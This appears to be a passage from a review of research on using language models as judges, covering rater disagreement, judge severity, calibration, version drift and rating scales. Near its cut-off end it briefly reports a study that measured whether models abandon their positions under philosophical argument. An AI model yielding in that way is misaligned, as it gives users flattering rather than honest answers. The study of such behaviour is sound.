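The code summaries contain a striking case. On those where all three raters gave different scores for content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median at 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. Held-out raters agreed with the rest of the panel at about zero, so the matched gap was −0.43 in both languages. Taken at face value, that is superhuman judging. (With three raters, holding one out leaves only two to pool, so the matched baseline removes little noise here.)

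To check, the researchers put a person in the judge's place. They held out one rater and used the other two to identify disputed summaries and to supply both the label and the human baseline. Averaged over the choice of held-out rater, the human stand-in appeared to beat the panel by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, led by 0.26 and 0.30, a smaller apparent advantage over humans than an ordinary rater had.

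A different control was possible for commit messages, which have six raters each. Three of them sort the messages by how far their scores spread, and the other three supply both the label and the human baseline. The researchers averaged the result over all 20 ways of choosing the sorting group. On the disputed half of the messages, GPT-4's apparent lead in judging the "why" shrank at each step:

| Comparison | GPT-4's lead |
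|---|---|
| Raw gap | 0.24 |
| Matched gap | 0.06 |
| Matched gap, separate raters for sorting | 0.03 |

The matched lead is not statistically significant, but GPT-4 kept a small, significant lead of 0.07 when the researchers treated it as a seventh rater and compared it with individuals one at a time. That comparison still relied on the ratings used to select the messages, so it is open to the same bias. GPT-4 trailed people by 0.20 in judging the "what", even on disputed messages.

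This weakens the assumption that pooling people's ratings produces the correct verdict. On the disputed "why" messages, a held-out person agreed with the rest of the panel at 0.57, and GPT-4 agreed with the label at 0.63. If every divergence from the label were a mistake, the panel's members would be making about as many mistakes as GPT-4.

### Newer judges on the same ratings

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* also tests three frontier models from 2026 on the same items with the original prompts. Agreement with the pooled label over all items was:

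| Criterion | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
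| Fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message, what | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All three models do worse than the held-out person in every row. More surprisingly, they don't consistently improve on much older judges. Opus 4.8 does better than the original judge in four rows, and the other two models do so in two rows each.

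The comparison somewhat favours the older judges. Earlier studies had picked them as the best of several on these datasets, and the newer models were given prompts chosen for the older ones. A constant shift in scores also lowers alpha, so GPT-5.5's alpha of −0.01 on Java conciseness could come from scoring more strictly than the panel rather than from failing to distinguish more concise items from less concise ones.

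The researchers also tried two methods that combine several verdicts, both running on GPT-5.4-mini. In CodeVisionary, agents score an item separately and then negotiate, while SE-Jury pools the results of different judging strategies. On readability, CodeVisionary scored 0.52 and SE-Jury 0.46, both statistically indistinguishable from the held-out person. On the "why" of commit messages, their scores fell to 0.37 and −0.04.

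### Two panels, one judge

Even when pooling works perfectly, it can produce a label for the wrong property. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tested this on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries by 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers separately rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

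Narayanan ran one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, on all the summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average. Depending on the criterion, the same scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', so anyone who had only the crowdworkers' labels would have rejected the judge.

A stronger judge would probably not have agreed better with the crowd. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, which has 64 times as many parameters, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' ratings correlated with the crowd's about as weakly, at 0.01 to 0.07. SummEval had already reported that the two panels were uncorrelated, and it used the expert ratings.

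It would be natural to assume that the crowdworkers clicked at random, but they agreed with each other well. One crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62. From the agreement between single raters, R₁, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a panel of k raters, meaning how well its average would correlate with that of another such panel:

R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

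For coherence, R₁ is 0.49 for the crowd and 0.56 for the experts, which gives panel reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.79. By panel reliability, the crowd's labels are slightly better.

The usual correction for noisy labels therefore doesn't reveal the problem. Dividing the judge's correlation by √R_k raises it for coherence from 0.57 to 0.64 with the experts and leaves it at 0.03 with the crowd. The correction accounts for how repeatable the ratings are (reliability), but agreement within one panel can't show whether they capture the property people want to know about (validity).

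To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in ratings depended on the system that wrote the summary and how much on the article:

| Ratings | Explained by system | Explained by article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowdworkers | about 1% | 11–16% |
| Judge | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Expected by chance | 1% | 6% |

The crowd's ratings vary with the article but hardly at all with differences in quality between the systems' summaries. They could consistently measure something, perhaps how readable or interesting the story was, but they are useless for ranking the 16 systems.

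It is unclear why the panels differ. Both received the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first-round scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. The crowdworkers were screened native English speakers who earned an average of $12 an hour, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Narayanan claims only that the panels are not interchangeable, not that the experts are right.

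The finding comes from one dataset and one family of judges. Of the 13 resources Narayanan examined, only SummEval had two separate panels rating the same items with enough detail for the full analysis. In machine translation, Freitag and colleagues had already found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently.

### Items with more than one defensible verdict

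Some items have no single correct verdict, even when a careful panel rates the right property. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons. The item can be ambiguous because raters lack the context to tell what the speaker meant, or the concept can be vague, as "stereotype" is without a definition.

Raters usually have to pick one verdict anyway, which researchers call *forced choice*. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this with *response sets*, in which raters tick every verdict they find reasonable. An invented example with 100 raters and two online comments shows what forced choice can hide:

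| Raters who | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| find only "toxic" reasonable | 40 | 20 |
| find both verdicts reasonable | 0 | 60 |
| find only "not toxic" reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| pick "toxic" if they must choose | 40 | 40 |
| accept "toxic" as reasonable | 40 | 80 |

For comment B, the table assumes that a third of the people who find both verdicts reasonable pick "toxic". Under forced choice the two comments look identical, and the majority label for both is "not toxic". But 80 people would accept "toxic" for comment B and only 40 for comment A. A judge that flags B is therefore marked wrong even though most of the panel would accept its verdict.

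More raters would not solve this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal the response sets unless the options cover every case, for example with a "maybe" that raters must use when both verdicts seem reasonable. What is missing is the share β of people who chose "not toxic" but would also have accepted "toxic". If f is the share who chose "toxic", then

share accepting "toxic" = f + β(1 − f)

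For comment B, β is 40/60, but a much smaller β can also matter. If β is 0.3 and a platform blocks any comment that at least half of raters would accept as toxic, a comment is blocked once 29% of raters choose "toxic" in the forced-choice question.

An early version of the study tested five judges on toxicity ratings from the Civil Comments dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the forced-choice labels. With β at 0, it also best matched people's allow-or-block decisions. With β at 0.3 or more, Mistral Small matched them best, and at 0.3 Sonnet's consistency with human decisions was 34.5% lower. Estimates of how common toxicity is were even more sensitive to β. At a cut-off of one half, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic outputs.

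These results depend on an assumption about people. Nobody had collected human response sets for the comments, so the researchers varied β. They argue that 0.3 is plausible because the two judges closest to human ratings, Sonnet and Mistral Small, had values of 0.32 and 0.44. But the other three judges had values between 0.04 and 0.11, so judges are a poor guide to what people would do. According to a later version of the paper, the researchers chose toxicity comments on which raters agreed little, so the effect would probably be smaller on a random sample.

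The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. It reports that a judge chosen with forced-choice labels can perform up to 31% worse than one chosen with response sets. In the study's experiments, about 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate the missing share and select judges almost as well as with full response sets.

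### Where people agree

Judges fall short even on items where the human raters were unanimous, which is harder to excuse than falling short on disputed or ambiguous ones. Elangovan and colleagues found that on SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, the judge's agreement with the human label was only 0.69 where all five people agreed. On unanimous commit messages, GPT-4 reached 0.87 for the "what" and 0.58 for the "why". On unanimous code summaries, GPT-4-turbo reached 0.63 to 0.68 for content adequacy.

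Some of these figures make agreement look worse than it is. The scores of the unanimous "why" messages are very skewed, which lowers alpha just as a dominant label lowers kappa. The researchers attribute the three frontier models' alphas of −0.03 to 0.30 on these messages to this skew. It can't be the whole reason, since GPT-4 got 0.58 on the same messages.

The human score of 1.00 on unanimous items is also too high, because selection now raises the score instead of lowering it. If people are again right 80% of the time and three of them agree on a yes-or-no verdict, a fourth person of equal skill will agree with them only 79% of the time. A fair test would have to select the unanimous items without using the held-out person's rating.

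For commit messages, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* used five raters to supply the label and sort the items by how much they agreed, then compared a sixth rater and GPT-4 with that label. On messages where the five agreed, the sixth rater's agreement with them was 0.93 for the "what" and 0.76 for the "why". GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower on both. But on readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on high-consensus snippets fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

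The same selection affects *Human-Ceiling Agreement* (HCA), a single score that the study proposes for ranking judges:

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

For each item, D is the judge's average distance from the individual human ratings and C is the raters' average distance from one another. R is the expected distance of a scorer who ignores the item and picks each score at random, as often as people use it overall. The item's weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative, so items people agree on count most. A judge no better than the random scorer gets 0, and the human reference is 1. On the "what" of commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79. On the "why", GPT-4 scored 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.76.

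However, a judge that scores below 1 may still be as good as a person. Scores above 1 are possible (CodeVisionary got 1.13 on readability), but the raters' own agreement determines the weights, which puts a newcomer of equal skill at a disadvantage. In the yes-or-no example with equally common verdicts, another person who is right 80% of the time would get an HCA of 0.58 against a panel of three and 0.68 against a panel of six. HCA is safer for comparing judges with one another than with people.

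Unanimity is even weaker evidence if the raters influenced each other. Agreement among SummEval's experts rose from an alpha of 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, after they had seen one another's scores. Some may have corrected real mistakes, and others may have just deferred to the other experts. The six people who rated the commit messages worked independently, so label errors are less likely to explain GPT-4's shortfall on the messages they agreed about.

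## Experiments on how strictly judges score

Existing ratings show how much people vary, but they are little help in measuring how strict an AI judge is, because the judge has often scored each item only once. Some researchers therefore run new experiments with methods that educational testers developed for human examiners. These experiments mainly measure *severity*, a rater's stable tendency to score lower than others do on the same items.

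### The crossed design

If one judge marks one pile of essays and a second judge marks another, a lower average from the second could mean a stricter judge or a worse pile. In a crossed design every judge scores every item, so the pile is the same for all of them. Each judge also scores each item several times, which makes it possible to tell apart:

- noise, the variation between one judge's repeated scores for the same essay
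- severity, the difference between judges' averages over all essays
- judge-specific disagreement, where a judge rates a particular essay higher or lower than its severity would predict

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 2,377 student essays. So much scoring would be a huge amount of work for people, but with AI judges it cost about $460. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analyses, fixing them before collecting the data. The essays were 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public dataset released in 2012. Each judge scored each essay at least three times, except that one judge became unavailable before the English part.

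ENEM essays get a score from 0 to 200 for each of five competencies, which add up to a total between 0 and 1,000. The variation in the judges' totals breaks down as follows:

| Source | Share of variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | 117 |
| Essay topic | 3.5% | 29 |
| Judge's severity | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judge's severity on particular topics | 1.0% | 16 |
| Judge-specific disagreement on essays | 14.3% | 59 |
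| Repeated runs | 7.8% | 43 |

Severity is the largest source after the essays themselves, and more than twice as large as noise.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual model for such data is the many-facet Rasch model. It describes the choice between two neighbouring scores, k and k − 1:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, and the other terms are:

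- θ, the quality of the item
- α, the severity of the rater
- δ, the difficulty of the dimension, which is higher if good scores are harder to get for, say, argument than for grammar
- τₖ, the category threshold, which is how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k

All four are in *logits*, the unit of log-odds. For an essay with θ = 2, a dimension with δ = 0.5 and a step with τₖ = 0.5, a judge with α = 0 has log-odds of 1, so it picks the higher of the two scores 73% of the time. With α = 1 that falls to 50%, and with α = 2 to 27%. Severity works much like the criterion in signal detection theory, except that it applies to every step of the scale.

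In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to ratings of summaries rather than essays, and used the part of the ratings it left unexplained to find items that are hard to judge. Sunkavalli's version adds a term for the repeated run and sets the human reference's severity to 0.

Human examiners usually mark only some of the items each, so researchers need the model to adjust for the missing scores. In a complete crossed design, every judge scores every item, and Sunkavalli's raw averages gave the same order of severity as the model.

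### A 219-point range

On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B was the only judge more lenient than the human reference, averaging 30 points above it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, averaging 189 points below it. The 219-point gap between them corresponds to 2.72 logits, so Llama's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were about 15 times Sonnet's.

Correlation with the human scores does not measure how severely a judge scores. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, and was slightly higher for Sonnet 4.6 (0.53) than for Llama (0.50). Quadratic-weighted kappa is affected by severity, but a kappa of 0.25 does not show that the judge scores 189 points too low.

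Two trained people independently scored every English essay, so their severity can be compared with the judges'. The two people's averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the averages of the 11 remaining judges differed by 15 to 33%. Eleven raters tend to have a wider range than two, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large among the judges as among the people.

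All 11 judges scored the English essays lower than people did, but in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), the language model was more lenient than the human raters. A judge's severity can also change from one task to another. Llama 3.3 was the most lenient judge in Portuguese but stricter than most in English. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the order of the judges nearly unchanged (a Kendall's tau of 0.89), while rewording the English one changed it considerably (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same Portuguese essays moved some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores.

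### Same ranking, different passes

Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. In this invented example, five students need 600 points to pass:

| Student | Human score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 800 | 640 |
| 2 | 720 | 720 | 560 |
| 3 | 640 | 680 | 520 |
| 4 | 600 | 640 | 480 |
| 5 | 560 | 520 | 360 |

The judges rank the students identically, and both correlate at 0.95 with the human scores. Judge A passes the same four students as the human marker. Judge B scores everyone 160 points lower than Judge A and passes only the first. It wrongly fails three students, 60% of the total and 75% of those who should have passed.

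In Sunkavalli's audit, with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed under the human reference but failed under Nova Lite, a cheap Amazon model. The share that Nova Lite failed must be higher among just the essays that passed under the reference. Another 1% of all essays failed under the reference but passed under Nova Lite. Nova Lite was the strictest of the cheap judges, at 148 points below the reference. Sonnet 4.6 was stricter, so 56% may not be the worst result in the panel.

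### Calibration on anchor essays

Anchor essays are essays with human scores that are used to calibrate a judge. The simplest method is to compute the judge's average offset from the human scores on the anchors and subtract it from the judge's other scores. In the example, Judge B's average is 144 points below the human marker's. Adding 144 points to each of Judge B's scores makes it pass the same four students as the human marker.

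Real judges improve less. With 100 anchors, Nova Lite wrongly failed 10% of all essays, down from 56%, but wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%. In total, 26% of its verdicts still disagreed with the reference, compared with 57% before. Averaged over the panel, the typical error (the root mean squared difference from the human score) fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. More anchors would probably not help much, because most of the remaining error is disagreement about particular essays.

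A judge's offset can also depend on the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this pattern would appear with any second rater, because some essays got their high human scores partly by luck. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges were still more generous to weak essays than to strong ones, relative to the human rater. One set showed no such pattern and another showed the reverse, so users can't assume how a judge will behave on their own material without checking.

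A judge can match the average human mark and still rank essays very differently from people. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had several models mark 55 scripts of five physics essays each. Without marked examples in the prompt, the models were harsher than people. Adding examples brought their average close to the human one, but their ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking. Unreliable human marks could also produce this result, and the researchers caution that the reliability of those marks limits what anyone can conclude.

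### Who marked the Portuguese essays?

The 56% figure is calculated as if the human scores were correct, but little is known about the people who gave them. Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura collected the essays in *Essay-BR* from two websites where students practise for the exam. They describe the markers only as experts, and each essay has a single set of scores. They converted scores that did not fit the official scale, for instance from 50 to 80. The official exam uses at least two trained markers per essay and adds another when they disagree too much.

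Silveira, Barbosa and Mauá (2024), in *A New Benchmark for Automatic Essay Scoring in Portuguese*, had two experienced graders re-mark 386 essays from one of these websites. The graders' weighted kappa was 0.69 with each other, but only 0.39 and 0.49 with the website's scores. Scores on the other website were skewed higher than those in the official exam. Silveira and colleagues suggest that either its markers were generous or few weak essays appeared on the site.

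Sunkavalli's sample probably comes mostly from this second website, because it uses the eight largest topics, with about 122 essays each, and the first website marked only about 20 per topic. If the markers were generous, the judges are less strict by official standards than they seem, and some of the essays that Nova Lite "wrongly" failed would have failed the real exam too. The 219-point range between judges is unaffected, because it does not depend on the human scores. *Evaluating Automated Scoring Models on Official ENEM Essays*, by Rossman, Silveira and Mauá, presents 157 labelled essays from the official exam, which would allow a better test.

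Undocumented markers can't explain the whole problem, because it also appears in English essays scored by trained raters. On one ASAP set, Sunkavalli used one trained rater as the reference and a pass mark of 4 out of 6. The uncalibrated judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, compared with 4% for the other trained rater.

### Repeated scoring

Averaging several runs makes a judge's scores more stable. The standard measure of this is dependability:

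φ(k) = σ²_essay / (σ²_essay + σ²_noise / k)

where k is the number of runs, σ²_essay is the variance between essays and σ²_noise is the variance between runs. With the panel-wide variances on the Portuguese essays, φ is about 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for three. Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with a single run and the other three with two.

But the formula has no term for severity, and even unlimited runs would remove only the noise, which is about a fifth of the variance not due to the essays or topics. Much of that noise came from the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Setting it to zero made the scores more repeatable but changed each tested judge's average by at most 9 points.

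On three of the four English sets, the best judge was clearly less accurate than a second trained rater, for example with an error of 3.54 points compared with the rater's 1.88. On the fourth, the judge's error was slightly smaller, at 2.63 points compared with 2.74. These results did not support Sunkavalli's prediction that judges would be as accurate as a second trained rater. All the judges had to answer in at most 100 tokens (word fragments), which left no room to reason before scoring, so judges that write out their reasoning first might do better.

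### Other predictions that failed

Large differences in severity could make the wrong judge look best when researchers compare judges by kappa. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offsets on half of the Portuguese essays, removed them from its scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by weighted kappa before and after. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was 0.029, well below the 0.107 a swap had to exceed to rule out chance. This is weak evidence that severity is harmless for choosing a judge. The panel's kappas range only from 0.18 to 0.38, so the test could have missed all but the largest changes in the ranking.

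A rater shows a halo effect when a general impression of an essay influences all its sub-scores, making them more alike than they should be. The unexplained parts of the sub-scores had an average correlation of 0.26 for the AI judges and 0.15 for trained people. This difference may not mean that the judges have a stronger halo effect, because they scored Portuguese essays and the people scored English ones, on different rubrics.

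Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and this time the judges showed less halo. Their median was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The measure is fragile, though, since the same people had values between 0 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only human raters. Sunkavalli regards the question as open and admits that there might have been no second test if the first had not shown more halo in the judges, as predicted. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request roughly halved the cheap judges' median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

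**Silent drift.** Sunkavalli also predicted that a new version of a model would change its severity while its agreement with people stayed the same. The severity did change in all five comparisons, by more than chance could explain:

| Version change | Shift in average score | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
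| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

But agreement also changed in four of the five cases, and the fifth is inconclusive. Tracking kappa can therefore show that a judge has changed, but not whether it has become stricter or more lenient.

### When the judge changes

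A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its average ENEM score fall by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before. Anchor essays help here too, because they and their human labels stay fixed, so a change in the scores they receive must come from the judge (*Who Drifted*, 2026). In Sunkavalli's data, scoring 20 anchors with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, took about 100 anchors. Recalibrating each version on 100 anchors removed the apparent 133-point fall on average, and in most individual cases the error was at most about 13 points.

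All of Sunkavalli's judges ran on one company's servers, so a shift in scores could come from the model or from the software that runs it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this ambiguity by having fixed copies of downloadable models score 348 machine-learning research proposals. Their pre-registered test contradicts the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially chosen anchors, but on a broader set of proposals the difference was small and could be due to chance.

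Some version changes can't be corrected with a single offset. Gemma 4, for example, was stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each of them. Calibration can't recover a ranking from scores that are nearly all equal.

GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, and their scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for 33% of the proposals. Calibration reduced that share to 19%. These figures compare the two models only with each other, so they don't show which was closer to human opinion.

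### Ratings of hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the Rasch model to hate speech. People had already rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The researchers gave nine AI models the same questions and placed the models on the scale derived from the human ratings. Here θ is how hateful the comment is, and a severe rater is one reluctant to call a comment hateful.

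All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, so they flagged hate more readily. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 on the study's scale, and GPT-OSS 120B had a severity of −0.76. Their odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 1.2 and 2.1 times those of a rater at 0. Among a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe.

Severity differed widely between questions, which a single value does not show. The models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely than their overall severity predicted to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. About 88% of both people and models found one comment about disabled people violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models said it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the questions about extreme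 content more literally. Asking about genocide first also made four of the nine models significantly less likely to flag hate.

These are examples of poor fit, where the ratings depart from what the Rasch model predicts. Researchers in the Rasch tradition keep the model and treat poor fit as a sign of a problem with the raters, the questions or the concept itself, whereas in many fields researchers would choose a more flexible model. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the category thresholds were out of order, so "strongly agree" did not consistently require a more hateful comment than "agree". The AI models still agreed well with one another about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. The answer scale may be partly at fault, because the dataset's creators had already had to merge the five answers on genocide into two for human raters.

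*Infit*, a common measure of fit for individual raters, compares how much a rater's scores vary around the model's predictions with how much they should vary. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, explain that the expected value is 1 and that values from 0.5 to 1.5 are usually considered acceptable. Values above this range suggest an erratic rater, while values below it mean the scores are too predictable, perhaps because the rater gives nearly everything a middling score.

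Sunkavalli's infit values were between 0.11 and 0.78, which means the judges' five sub-scores for an essay were more alike than the measurement model predicts. Sunkavalli therefore checked every conclusion about severity against raw averages. In the hate-speech study, each AI model rated each comment only once under each set of instructions, so random variation in its ratings is hard to separate from a consistent response to a particular comment.

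Human raters can fit the model poorly too. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, screened 80 human raters, starting with the infit range of 0.5 to 1.5, and kept 12.

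## Experiments that change the scale or the cut-off

Severity is a trait of the judge, but researchers choose the rating scale and the score that counts as a pass. Some have varied the scale or the pass score while keeping the judges and the items the same. Others have published enough detail to work out how a different choice would have affected the results.

### Three numeric ranges

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items, drawn equally from six datasets, on all three scales in sessions about a week or more apart. Six AI judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same items. The students and AI judges could all give fractional scores, so a 3.7 on the 0–5 scale is as precise as a 74 on the 0–100 scale. The experiment therefore tests the numeric range, not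 the number of available scores.

The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_raters + σ²_residual)

This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than from the raters or from leftover disagreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one side consistently scores lower. Between the average of the people and the average of the judges, it was:

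| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

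The 0–5 scale gave the best agreement with people overall and on four of the six datasets. The best scale was 0–100 for sentence similarity and 0–10 for chatbot answers, though 0–10 was the worst on the other five datasets. Among the individual judges, the small model Mistral 7B agreed best with people on 0–100.

The figures for all 150 items are higher than the average of the six datasets (0.72 on the 0–5 scale), because mixing very different tasks adds variation between items. The same effect hides how much the judges disagree with one another. On the 0–5 scale, the judges' panel had a reliability of 0.944 over all items, but only 0.632 on chatbot answers and 0.573 on summaries. The human panel, which was twice as large, reached 0.899 and 0.930 on those two. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a human panel of six, the same size as the judges' panel, would still reach about 0.82 and 0.87.

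Li and colleagues suggest that the numeric range changes how raters calibrate their scores, but they did not test this. The weak result for 0–10 may have more to do with the human raters than with the judges, which agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the others. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0–10, agreement with the judges fell from 0.839 to 0.751 for the six men, but only from 0.831 to 0.805 for the six women. With so few raters, one or two unusual people could produce that difference.

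The advantage of 0–5 is also small compared with other sources of variation. With 25 items, the 95% interval around an ICC of 0.517 runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.75. Comparisons between scales are more precise because they use the same items. However, the results for two of the judges also changed noticeably when Li and colleagues varied the temperature. Gemini's agreement with people on 0–100 was 0.704 at one setting and 0.784 at another, a larger difference than any between the three scales over all items. Across two judges and four temperatures, 0–5 was clearly the best scale in five of eight comparisons.

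A judge can score the same item differently on different scales, even after the scores are converted to a common range. When Li and colleagues converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1, the judges' agreement with themselves across scales averaged 0.958 on moral decisions but 0.740 on chatbot answers. Some of that disagreement would probably appear on a single scale too, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1, which makes their answers vary from run to run.

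### What happens to the middle verdict

Changing a three-level verdict to pass or fail requires deciding whether the middle level counts as a pass. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on plans for using software tools, such as looking up an account and then sending a message. Each judge scored every plan 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, their inputs, their order and whether they covered the user's request.

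The ground truth comes from a rule-based program that compares each plan with a reference plan and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. Human annotators checked 120 of the harder plans and accepted 92.7% of the program's scores. They saw each score before deciding, which may have made them more likely to accept it, and only one person checked each plan.

If p is the program's score and ℓ is the judge's, agreement is 1 − |p − ℓ|. Verma and colleagues then converted the judges' verdicts to two levels:

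| Judge | Agreement, three levels | Agreement, two levels | Share of 0.5 verdicts | Two levels if every 0.5 were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 87.6% | 94.7% | 15.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 95.4% | 14.0% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 94.7% | 18.6% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.8% | 96.6% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 26.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 90.0% | 12.2% | 77.8% |

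GPT-OSS-20B moved from fifth place to first, and the two rankings are almost unrelated (Spearman correlation of 0.03). But the conversion turned each 0.5 into whichever verdict matched the program, so a judge that chose 0.5 was always counted as agreeing with it. Verma and colleagues point out that the judges that chose 0.5 most often gained the most, and they recommend keeping three levels.

In practice, there is no answer key to decide whether a judge's 0.5 means pass or fail. The last column shows the opposite extreme by subtracting the 0.5 verdicts. A fixed rule, such as counting every 0.5 as a fail, would put each judge's score between the two extremes, and these ranges overlap so much that the judges could rank in almost any order.

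The paper's counts for one pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, show the effect of a fixed rule more clearly. The two agree on 97% of verdicts if a score of 0.5 counts as a pass, but on only 73% if it counts as a fail, mainly because GPT-OSS-20B often gave 0.5 where Claude gave 1. Kappa is about 0.3 under both rules.

### Partial capitulation

The same choice arises with human labels. *Beyond Social Pressure* used GPT-4o to judge whether models had held their position against a philosophical argument, partly given in or fully given in. One annotator's labels for 152 responses compare with the judge's as follows:

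| | Judge: held | Judge: partial | Judge: full |
|---|---|---|---|
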